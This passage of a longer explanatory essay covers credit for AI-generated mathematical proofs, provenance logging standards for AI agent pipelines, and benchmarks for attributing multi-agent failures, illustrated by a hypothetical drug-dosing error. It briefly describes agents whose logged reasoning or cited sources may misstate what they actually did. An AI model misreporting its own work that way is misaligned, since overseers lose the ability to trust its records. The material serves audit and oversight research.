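None of this helps with credit, because the kernel would also accept a proof that someone had copied word for word. A Lean proof contains a complete record of its logical dependencies. When the auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt a proof that Anthropic released in December, it traced 55,855 definitions and theorems down to three standard axioms (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). But if a model takes an argument from a 2016 paper and proves it again inside the file, the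 argument becomes one more lemma, with nothing to connect it to the paper.

Priority depends on dates, which the kernel does not verify either. Buckmaster and Alpöge's check of 22 August is good evidence that they reached their Euler result first, but only if other people trust the date. Here nobody has to, because OpenAI recognises their priority on that theorem and claims priority only for Navier–Stokes.

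### A company on the byline, or a model

Anthropic released that December proof with a five-page paper signed by Claude. The proof settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts those five pages with a century of research. In the release, Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the result and its own researchers with reading it, confirming it and improving its presentation.

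This division of labour is clearer than OpenAI's corporate byline. It resembles the one in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which in August described a result on the Riemann zeta function as Claude's, said that two staff mathematicians had validated it, and thanked two outside experts by name. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had drawn on decades of research by mathematicians.

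However, Claude cannot answer for an error. OpenAI can, but its name on a paper does not tell readers whether a model or a person had the ideas. A contributor list with a named employee as guarantor would show both where the ideas came from and who answers for errors. It is too early to know whether the invariant subspace paper leaves anyone out. Specialists have plenty of earlier work to compare it with, since mathematicians had already found counterexamples in other kinds of spaces and preprints on the Hilbert-space version appeared in 2023.

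In practice, the companies correct their models' papers. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in the repository where it had posted the manuscripts.

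That was fast compared with the journal that published Monsanto's ghostwritten review, which took eight years to act after the emails became public. But OpenAI was both producer and publisher, so no editor could have forced a withdrawal if it had refused. The error was also simple, because a sign is either right or wrong, whereas a company can argue for a long time about whether it owed somebody a citation.

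### What mathematicians asked for

On 11 September, Terence Tao (2026) announced *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists accept that AI may speed up real understanding, but they object that competition between companies rewards quick announcements over readable arguments, attribution and careful review.

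Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but they published early once word had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". Attribution takes time too, because someone must read the older literature to work out which ideas the model used. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, had already called for proper attribution and human responsibility.

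Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists. He predicted that their objections would age badly, because ideas of what counts as a proof or as understanding have changed before. He added that some human proofs are also too long for any one person to absorb. He may be right about understanding, but he does not answer the complaint about attribution, since Miller's paper would deserve a citation however mathematics changes. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explained his refusal to sign in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), which also appeared on Tao's blog.

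The Clay Mathematics Institute must decide how to award its $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI does not intend to claim. Under a rule quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier. It can mention the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award. On 4 December, the institute wrote in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind its rules still hold and that there is value in evaluating solutions without hurry. It could therefore give at least part of the prize to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, even though they did not finish the proof.

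## What must be logged to show who did what?

Some questions about the Navier–Stokes proof depend on agents' logs that OpenAI had not fully released by mid-September. But releasing a log does little to settle a dispute if the log omits the disputed fact. To show who did what, a log has to record each output's *provenance*, meaning its sources, the steps taken to produce it, and who or what took them.

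### The bad run in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance using three kinds of things and the links between them:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a trial report or one version of a draft.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

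PROV's agents include people, organisations and ordinary software, so physician R and the hospital count as well as the models. In PROV's terms, the bad run of the dosing example looks like this:

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it produced | Agent | Acting on behalf of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The hospital's order | Assignments | Planning model | The operator |
| S1's search | Assignment, trial report (5 mg) | Search note (50 mg) | S1 | Planning model |
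| S2's search | Assignment | Empty result | S2 | Planning model |
| Drafting | S1's note | Draft (50 mg) | D | Planning model |
| Checking | Draft, and whatever source C opened | "Pass" | C | Planning model |
| Signing | Draft, C's "pass" | Signed summary (50 mg) | R | R's employer |

PROV also has a link for *derivation*, where one entity comes from another. The signed summary derives from the draft, the draft from S1's note, and the note from the trial report. An investigator who followed these links backwards would find that the dose had changed from 50 mg to 5 mg between the report and the note. PROV would not flag the change, because it records that the note came from the report, not whether S1 read the report correctly.

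Derivation requires more than use. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, the draft would not derive from S2's empty result even if D had received it. W3C does not specify how to decide such cases, so whoever makes the record must decide. These decisions also affect credit. If OpenAI's logs showed that an agent had opened a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, that would establish use, but mathematicians could still disagree about whether the proof derived from the paper.

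The last column of the table matters for accountability because when one PROV agent delegates work to another, the delegating agent "retains some responsibility for the outcome". In W3C's example, a university department asks a student to publish a web page about it. The department's request may matter a great deal, even though it may not matter which student did the work. PROV uses "responsibility" loosely enough to include software, so an investigator has to follow the chain of delegation past the planning model to a person or organisation.

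### From activities to model calls

The table treats C's check as a single activity, although it may involve several model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover these calls. Each use of a tool links to the model calls that informed it, and each call links to its prompt, its response and a description of the model, including its provider and settings. A wrapper around the model captures this as the program runs, so the record does not depend on the model's own account of what it did.

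The scheme is general, and its test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors take measurements as the printer makes each layer, a simulation predicts the effect of different choices for the next layer, and an agent picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one mistake could affect thousands of layers. Someone who notices a bad decision can use the record to trace it back to the sensor data or forward to everything that relied on it. In the dosing case, a backward search from the summary would lead to S1's note. A forward search from the note would find any other summaries that had copied the 50 mg, and the hospital would need to withdraw those quickly.

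Souza and colleagues show that such queries are possible, but they give no accuracy figures, so their work doesn't show how often the queries find the real cause of a failure. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished.

### Traces for engineers, credentials for readers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for traces, which are made up of *spans*, each a timed record of one operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists what a program should record when it calls an agent. The only fields it always requires are the operation name and the provider. The program should add the agent's name and version, the model it requested and any data source if these are available. A separate field records which model answered, which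 helps when an intermediary passes requests to another company's model.

The conventions make instructions, inputs and outputs optional and include a warning that these may contain sensitive information. If the operator leaves them out, an engineer can learn that C ran for four seconds, but not what it compared. The error field would be empty because it covers failures such as timeouts, and C's check finished normally. No standard field identifies the party responsible for an agent, although operators can add their own fields. The standard fields may change, as Wang (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they were still in development on 21 August, with no official release.

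The *content credentials* of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) are meant for people who receive a finished file, and can accompany an image, video or document. A credential contains statements about how the file came about, a claim that brings these statements together, and a digital signature on the claim (C2PA, 2026). It also contains a *hash* of the file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing the file changes its hash, so the credential no longer matches. The statements can cover the file's "ingredients", such as an earlier version or the prompt given to a model.

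A valid credential shows only that the information is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a trusted list (C2PA, 2025), so these statements could still be false. According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), the signature comes from the tool's vendor, so documenting the role of a named person such as R takes an additional statement. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) covers a newer type of statement that discloses AI use and can include the degree of human oversight. In the bad run, the summary could therefore carry a valid credential stating that a physician had overseen it, when the credential would only show that the 50 mg had not been altered since signing.

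| | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A whole run, as a network of links | Operations, grouped into a trace | A finished file and its ingredients |
| Main user | Someone tracing an error or its effects | The engineer who runs the system | Someone who receives the file |
| What it could show about C | The prompt, the response and the documents C used | That C ran, when and on which model, with the text if the operator chose to record it | That an AI tool took part, if the signer included this |

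### Five conditions for a fair verdict

A log can follow any of these formats and still lack the information needed to judge anyone. Nian and colleagues, who gave the example of the log that missed a delegation, propose five conditions for a defensible audit, each of which supports one part of the auditor's verdict.

| Condition | What the auditor can then tell | How a log of the bad run could fail |
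|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened | It records that C ran, but not what C read |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context | It omits an earlier attempt in which C rejected the figure |
| Checkable policies | Whether the action broke a rule | It has no field for the source C consulted |
| Recoverable responsibility chain | Who acted for whom | It names C, but not the planning model or the operator |
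| Evidence integrity | Whether to trust the record | The operator can edit it unnoticed |

How much the log covers matters because an action can look very different in context. If an operator reran C until it returned "pass", a log of only the final attempt would make it look as if C had returned "pass" the first time.

Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately. A log could include every action and still be nearly useless if each entry records only that an agent called a tool, or it could describe half the actions thoroughly and omit the rest. The researchers also measure both how many phases are missing and how much of the run is missing, because one phase might be a single step or a thousand.

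Gaps in the log are hard to interpret. If there is no entry for R opening the trial report, R may never have opened it or may have read a paper copy. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they regard the problem as unsolved. Such markers would help more with software than with a physician reading at a desk.

### One missing field

Suppose the operator has a rule that C must compare every dose with the original trial report before R signs. To decide whether the operator kept the rule, an auditor needs to know which source C consulted, when C finished and when R signed. Call this set of required fields F, and let L be all the fields that the log preserves about the relevant steps. By Nian and colleagues' definition, the rule is decidable only if

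F ⊆ L

so that every required field is somewhere in the log. If no entry records which source C consulted, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. Adding a million more entries without that field would make no difference.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it is useful for designing logs. It implies that designers should start from the rules they will want to check and then choose the fields needed to check them, instead of recording whatever the software happens to produce.

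The result is slightly too strong as stated. If the timestamps show that C finished after R had signed, the operator broke the rule, whatever source C used. But while the field is missing, nobody can ever show that the operator complied, so an operator that wants to be able to prove compliance has a good reason to record it. The result also applies only to rules that a machine can check. It doesn't cover a requirement that C check "carefully", because no field would settle whether C had done so.

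### From editable to signed

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity.

| Level | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link would expose a change to the text of an entry |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before | Whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate everything after it |
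| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

In a hash chain, the hash of entry n is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the function that calculates hashes. If someone changed C's result from "fail" to "pass" in entry 5, then h₅ would change, and the stored h₆ would no longer match.

Operators have to make a log tamper-evident as they write it. Signing an editable log a month later shows that nobody has changed it since the signing, but doesn't rule out changes during that month.

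### How practical is it?

Nian and colleagues support their case with three kinds of evidence, all from tools they built. One is a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from a model without validating it. These are security flaws, not missing logs, so the evidence is indirect. They argue that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, though an insecure project could still keep detailed ones. I would also treat the count with caution. When they ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, automated sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mainly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

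Aegis is a program that intercepts each call from an agent to a tool, decides whether to allow it, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. However, Aegis recorded only which component made each call, not the full chain of delegation behind it.

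They also tested what an auditor could recover without a log. Their method slightly alters each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against them, and looks for the points where one agent's pattern changes to another's. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a separate test with every agent identifier removed, its agent-level accuracy was only 22 to 24%. Guessing would score about as well if the test only required choosing among four or five agents, but the other methods scored 4% at most, so the test was probably harder than that.

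In the dosing case, this method would point to the wrong model. D wrote the sentence containing the 50 mg, so the pattern in the words would identify D. S1 introduced the error and C passed it, but neither wrote any of the summary.

### A log entry for C's check

Suppose that C never opened the trial report and compared the draft with S1's note instead. Both gave 50 mg, so C passed the figure. A minimal log entry for the check could look like this:

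| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:22, before R signed | Could R have relied on this check? |
| Input seen | D's draft, version 1: "50 mg" | Was the error already there when C started? |
| Source consulted | S1's note: "50 mg" | Could C have caught the error from what it read? |
| Model version | Model C, with its vendor, exact version and settings | Whose model was it, and can anyone repeat the check? |
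| Instruction | "Check every figure against its source", version 3 | Did C do what the operator asked? |
| Result | "Pass", no discrepancies, sent to R | What did C contribute, and what did R know? |
| Delegating agent | Planning model | What gave C this task and these documents? |
| Accountable party | The operator, with a named employee | Who has to explain the check? |

The "source consulted" field changes the explanation of the failure. If it listed the trial report, C would have passed 50 mg despite consulting a report that gave 5 mg, which would suggest a fault in the model. Here it lists S1's note, and the instruction did not specify whether "source" meant the note or the original report, so the investigation would turn to whoever wrote the instruction. In the good run, an entry listing the trial report would be the evidence that C deserved its mention in the hospital's statement.

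The software around C should fill in these fields, because C might list a document it never opened. The software also needs to log every document C opens. Otherwise, the absence of the trial report from the entry would not show that C never opened it.

The organisations have to agree before the run which party is accountable, since no software can work that out from C's behaviour. The field identifies who must give an explanation. It does not establish whether that party must also pay, or must by law keep the log and hand it over.

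### Other companies' systems, secrets and storage

S1 belongs to an outside vendor, so the operator can log what it sent to S1 and what came back, but not what happened in between. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those governed by one organisation, those run by several organisations under shared rules, and those on the open internet. With each kind, more of the controls lie outside any one organisation's reach. People also copy outputs into emails and reports, which can strip out the record of who produced them. Nian and colleagues do not know how several organisations with partial logs could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record.

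As a partial solution, both sides of a hand-off can record the same reference number and a hash of what passed between them. In the bad run, this would be enough to trace the error to S1, even if the vendor never explained how it happened, because the trial report gave 5 mg and S1's note gave 50 mg.

Vendors may refuse to share their instructions to a model because these are trade secrets. A vendor could instead let an independent auditor read the instructions in confidence, or give the operator only a hash of them at the time of the run. If the vendor later disclosed the instructions, the hash would let it prove that they were the original version.

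Patients' records raise a similar problem, since privacy law generally favours collecting less data and a full log collects more. Nian and colleagues recommend recording selectively, redacting and encrypting, but acknowledge that they have not established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Hashing may not hide short entries. A drug has few plausible doses, so someone could hash each one until they found a match, unless the operator had mixed in a secret random number first. Where redaction is necessary, C2PA sensibly requires the credential to declare that a statement was removed, so an auditor at least knows that something is missing.

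Text takes little space to store. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. If these averaged 1,000 words, or about 6 kilobytes, they would take up roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Documents and tool outputs could need much more space, but the operator can store each document once and refer to it by its hash. People's time to read the log is scarcer than storage, which is a good reason to record the fields in a form that software can search.

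### A log in the suspect's hands

After the bad run, the operator would be under suspicion and also control the main record. Drug companies' writers were in the same position when they reportedly erased their manuscripts' file histories. Even level 3 doesn't fully solve this conflict if the operator holds the signing key.

The operator can make its log more credible by sending the latest hash to an outsider at the end of each run. Any later change to the log would produce a different hash from the one the outsider holds. C2PA uses independent time-stamping services similarly. An operator could still omit an entry or record a false one, but it would have to do so before knowing which entries would matter. The vendors' own logs of each hand-off would make an omission easier to spot.

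Some log entries may be misleading even if nobody has tampered with them. Souza and colleagues explain the printing agent's decision by retrieving the model's stored response and treating it as the reasoning behind the decision. But the reasons a model writes down may not be what drove its answer. C might write that it had compared the dose with the trial evidence when it had only matched two identical numbers.

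Investigators can use such text as a lead and test it against what the software recorded directly, such as which documents C opened. They can also *replay* the run, restarting it from a recorded point with one thing changed. If C received the trial report in place of S1's note and then flagged the 50 mg, that would be good evidence that the missing report mattered. One replay isn't enough, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Replay also requires the vendor to keep the old version of the model available. OpenTelemetry has a field for the random seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same result.

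## Can the agent at fault be found from the record?

Even if the operator of the dosing pipeline has a complete log of the bad run, someone still has to read it and work out which component went wrong. *Failure attribution* means using a trace to find the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. This is slow by hand, so since 2025 researchers have been testing whether models can do it. Models have become much better at it, but the tests have also shown that experts often disagree about the right answer, and that the answer can depend on the researcher's definition of fault.

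### The decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed the definition that most later work uses. Let τ be a run in which one agent acts at each step, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with the correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

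Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

so that correcting this one step would have turned the failure into a success.

A run can contain several decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest and hold the agent that acted at that step responsible for the failure. This gives every failed run a single answer, which makes methods easy to score. They don't argue that the earliest error is also the worst.

The definition covers only steps that someone has already judged to be mistakes. Model D wrote "50 mg" because S1's note gave 50 mg. Writing 5 mg would have made the summary correct, but copying the note was arguably not a mistake, so D is not a candidate. *CoLFA* (2026), which presents a method based on the same definition, similarly warns that a step can contain wrong content without being where the decisive error occurred.

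### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were practical questions that required browsing the web, reading files or running code. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their 126 runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

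Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the traces, giving each one agent and one step. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. The definition concerns what would have happened after a correction, but nobody reran the systems with the corrections made, so the labels rest on the experts' judgement of what would have happened.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, look for the error in each trace in three ways: reading the whole trace at once, going step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the trace contained the error. Reading the whole trace was best for identifying the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short traces, a random guess would find the right step 19% of the time,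 more often than GPT-4o did when it read the whole trace. On the longest traces, all three methods almost never found the right step.

More encouragingly, 43% of GPT-4o's whole-trace answers on Magentic-One's runs were within five steps of the label. When the researchers added up the verdicts across those runs, all three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that failed most often. Combined verdicts can therefore show an engineer which component needs work, even if the method is unreliable about any single run.

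### Newer models on the same traces

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When, using only prompts.

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
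| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These figures seem to come from only 28 long and 63 short traces, about half the benchmark, so they are less precise than they look. The percentages for the long traces are all multiples of 1/28, and those for the short traces are all multiples of 1/63. On the long traces, Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of 28 (95% confidence interval about 64 to 92%) and the right step in 10 (about 21 to 54%). Opus 4.8 found the right step in only one more trace than Opus 5.

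The improvement since 2025 is still too large to be due to chance, because GPT-4o's best step-level accuracy on the long traces was below 9%. Some of it might reflect memorization, as the labels became public in 2025 and newer models could have seen them in training.

Simple checks can also often identify the agent at fault in long traces. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a simple program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift away from the task. It named the right agent in 65.5% of the 58 long traces, probably because a few agents do most of the work and one of them is often at fault. Opus 5's 82.1% should be compared with that figure, and with so few traces the true gap could be small.

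Zheng and colleagues suspected that a model's internal activations contain more information about a failure than its answers do. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from those activations. With Qwen 7B, a small open model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short traces, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They raised the model's own score to 30.2% by strengthening the connection between the parts that seemed to locate the error and the parts that wrote the answer. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled traces and so could pick up the annotators' habits, while the prompted model had seen no labels.

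### Tracing an error forwards and backwards

Other researchers have tried to get more out of older models by giving them a procedure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a method called EMFA, which uses GPT-4o in five stages:

1. **Find where the failure shows.** EMFA works out from the original question what a successful answer would need, then finds the step that gave the final answer. In the dosing case, this would be the summary with 50 mg in it.
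2. **Map who used what.** It divides the trace into subtasks and links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. The map would link S1's note to D's draft, and the draft to C's check.
3. **Follow the error.** Starting from the failure, it traces these links back to every step that fed into it. It then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered and whether later steps passed it on, changed it or corrected it. It also looks separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
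4. **Make a shortlist.** It keeps up to two suspects from the chain of errors and up to two from the loops.
5. **Test each suspect.** It asks whether a small repair at that step would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, a set of rules separates the step that introduced the error from steps that only carried it along.

EMFA would probably name S1 in the bad run and treat D as a carrier. C is harder to classify, because the method makes an exception for a later step that makes an important decision about how the run proceeds, and C's "pass" sent the summary to R. The fifth-stage rules would then favour S1, since it introduced the error.

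On Who&When, EMFA found the right step in 32.8% of the long traces and 50.0% of the short ones, and named the right agent in 74.1% and 66.7%, respectively. Both search strategies contributed. Step-level accuracy on the long traces fell to 1.7% without the chain of errors, and accuracy on the short traces fell to 33.3% without the loops.

Liao and colleagues call this the best step-level result so far, but their comparison leaves out a system called RAFFLES, which Naagarajan and Streif list at 51.6% on the short traces. The new closed models, with no special procedure, also did about as well as EMFA. Matching them is an achievement for EMFA, which uses a much older model, but the similar scores suggest that much of its advantage will disappear as models improve. EMFA did worse with each of the three other models tested, so its prompts may suit GPT-4o in particular.

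The test in EMFA's fifth stage, "counterfactual verification", is also weaker than its name suggests. A model reads the trace and gives an opinion about what would have happened, but EMFA doesn't rerun anything to check. The experts arrived at the labels in the same way.

Trained models can score much higher on other data. *ASCon*, by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), presents a model that named the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. However, an automated process made the labels in its test set, partly by inserting errors into runs. A trained model may learn to recognize inserted errors, which would help less with a natural mistake like S1's.

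### What the agent saw

Who&When records what each agent wrote but leaves out the instructions, messages and documents it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from outputs alone. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs by three systems, one of them a single coding agent. Its traces include inputs, tool results and each system's configuration, and researchers can rerun the systems.

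Chen and colleagues again used GPT-4o, but ran it as an agent that could look up the inputs and outputs of any step. They also gave it the correct answer to each task or, for coding tasks, the test results.

| What GPT-4o could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Without the correct answer, accuracy with full traces fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

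The bad run shows why inputs matter. With only the outputs, an investigator would see S1 report 50 mg, D write 50 mg and C return "pass". If they knew the right dose was 5 mg, they would suspect S1. But the outputs would be the same if the trial report had misprinted the dose and S1 had read it correctly. The investigator could tell these cases apart only by checking the report S1 received. C's input matters just as much, as we saw from the log entry for its check.

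Replay added only about seven correct steps across the 220 runs. GPT-4o proposed up to three suspects, and the software restarted the run with each suspected mistake corrected. It then checked whether the agents behaved as expected over the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped there because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not rescue the run. Stopping early makes the test practical, but the test cannot establish that an error was decisive in Zhang and colleagues' sense, which requires the corrected run to succeed.

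Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o found the right step in 52% of the runs where the labelled error was in the last third of the trace, but in only 8% where it was in the first third. An early error may show no effect until much later, when another agent's step looks like the problem. S1's error was also early, but it would be easier to trace because the dosing run is so short.

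### When experts disagree

All of the accuracy figures so far depend on the assumption that each failure has one correct label. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They paid three experts to go through 289 traces independently and mark every step that helped cause the failure. For each step, the experts gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. They could mark as many steps as they liked.

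Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should do the task. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first and blame the step that began with code, while another would accept either approach.

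According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks misjudged the models by treating reasonable answers as wrong. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how well its ranking matches, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long traces, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the short ones, where guessing scored 0.31.

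A single label hides a lot of reasonable disagreement, but it can't explain all of the early failures, because newer models scored much higher on the same labels. A ranking is also easier to do well on than a test with one right answer, and In and colleagues mostly used stronger models than GPT-4o, so it is difficult to say how much of the better performance came from the scoring.

The instructions may also explain some of the disagreement. MP-Bench's experts had no rule for choosing among mistakes. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step under a shared rule. Their agreement on steps before any discussion was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies measured agreement differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a shared rule probably makes experts more consistent, which is useful for scoring but doesn't show that the rule is right.

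### A method that never reads the trace

Naagarajan and Streif questioned the labels in another way. They studied AI agents doing customer service for an airline and a shop, and tried a method that always named the last step of the run. On three sets of failures, it matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. It beat every trace-reading method they tested, including GPT-4o.

The method did so well because most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the task was still possible, often by handing the customer to a human. The labelling rule placed the decisive step at the point of giving up, which is nearly always at the end. On two other sets, where agents more often took harmful actions, the same method scored only 15% and 41%.

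The researchers then used replay to look for a decisive step in each failure, meaning a step that made success impossible. Success in these tasks depends on the final state of a database, so they could check after each step whether the correct actions would still produce the right result. They found a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the other 530, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped.

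The 530 failures may still have had causes. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, giving up would be a decisive error, because continuing correctly would have led to success. But Naagarajan and Streif's test requires a point of no return, and an agent that stops too soon never reaches one. The share of failures with a confirmed step ranged from none for one airline agent to 87.4% for a telecoms agent in a related benchmark.

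Naagarajan and Streif themselves point out that the finding does not discredit the whole field. On Who&When, the best method based only on position matched 12% of the labels for long traces and 16% for short ones, well below EMFA's results. Six of ten published results on that benchmark were clearly better than position alone, though the best result for long traces in Zhang and colleagues' original study was not one of the six.

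Because of these problems, *ReplayRCA* (2026) rejects scoring methods against labels. An annotator's choice is open to dispute, and a method that finds a different but equally good repair gets no credit. The paper instead proposes replaying the run with the suspected step corrected and checking whether the run then succeeds. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) treats replay as essential.

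Replay needs a control, however, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes a debugging system, DoVer, that accepts a correction if it works in two of three replays. If an agent would recover 40% of the time with no correction, a useless correction would pass that test about 35% of the time. *ReplayRCA* therefore compares each corrected rerun with one that repeats the original action. The replay also has to start from conditions close enough to the original, which is the subject of *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

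### Who is at fault in the bad run?

S1, C and R could each have prevented the dosing error, so all three of their errors are decisive. Even perfect replay would not identify a single agent at fault, and a researcher needs another rule to choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues' rule picks the earliest, which is S1's.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake, the run can still recover, so the decisive step is the one where that component fails to catch it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and the checking agent that misses it is at fault. In the bad run, the component at fault would be C, or R if the signer counts as a component.

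Their formal version defines the decisive step as

t* = the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails

C could still have rejected the draft after S1's misreading, and R could still have refused to sign after C's "pass". If R is part of the system, failure becomes inevitable only when R signs.

The choice of boundary therefore determines who is at fault. An operator will find that C failed if it treats R as outside the pipeline, and that R failed if it treats R as the last component. Extending the boundary to include the hospital pharmacist who dispenses the drug could move the decisive step again.

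The formal version is also hard to apply literally to models, because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. D might, by luck, have noticed that 50 mg was an odd dose. As long as a later component could still catch the error, failure is not inevitable, so the decisive step moves towards the end of the run. Counting only components with a duty to check prevents this, but then someone has to decide which components had that duty.

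*Repairs for Whom?* describes another method, Causal Agent Replay, which reruns steps and picks the latest one with a significant effect on the outcome.

| Rule | At fault in the bad run |
|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Zhang and colleagues) | S1 |
| Last missed check (Chen and colleagues) | C, or R if the signer counts |
| Latest step with a significant effect (Causal Agent Replay) | Probably C, since nobody can rerun R |
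| Every step an expert marks, ranked by agreement (In and colleagues) | Probably S1, C and R, in an order that depends on the experts |
| Always the last step (Naagarajan and Streif's baseline) | R |

The earliest rule is useful for finding where an error came from, but it has a serious weakness in any pipeline with a checker, because an error always comes before the check that misses it. If checker C passed every figure it received, a thousand failed runs could still all be attributed to other components, and an engineer reading the totals would not learn that C was useless.

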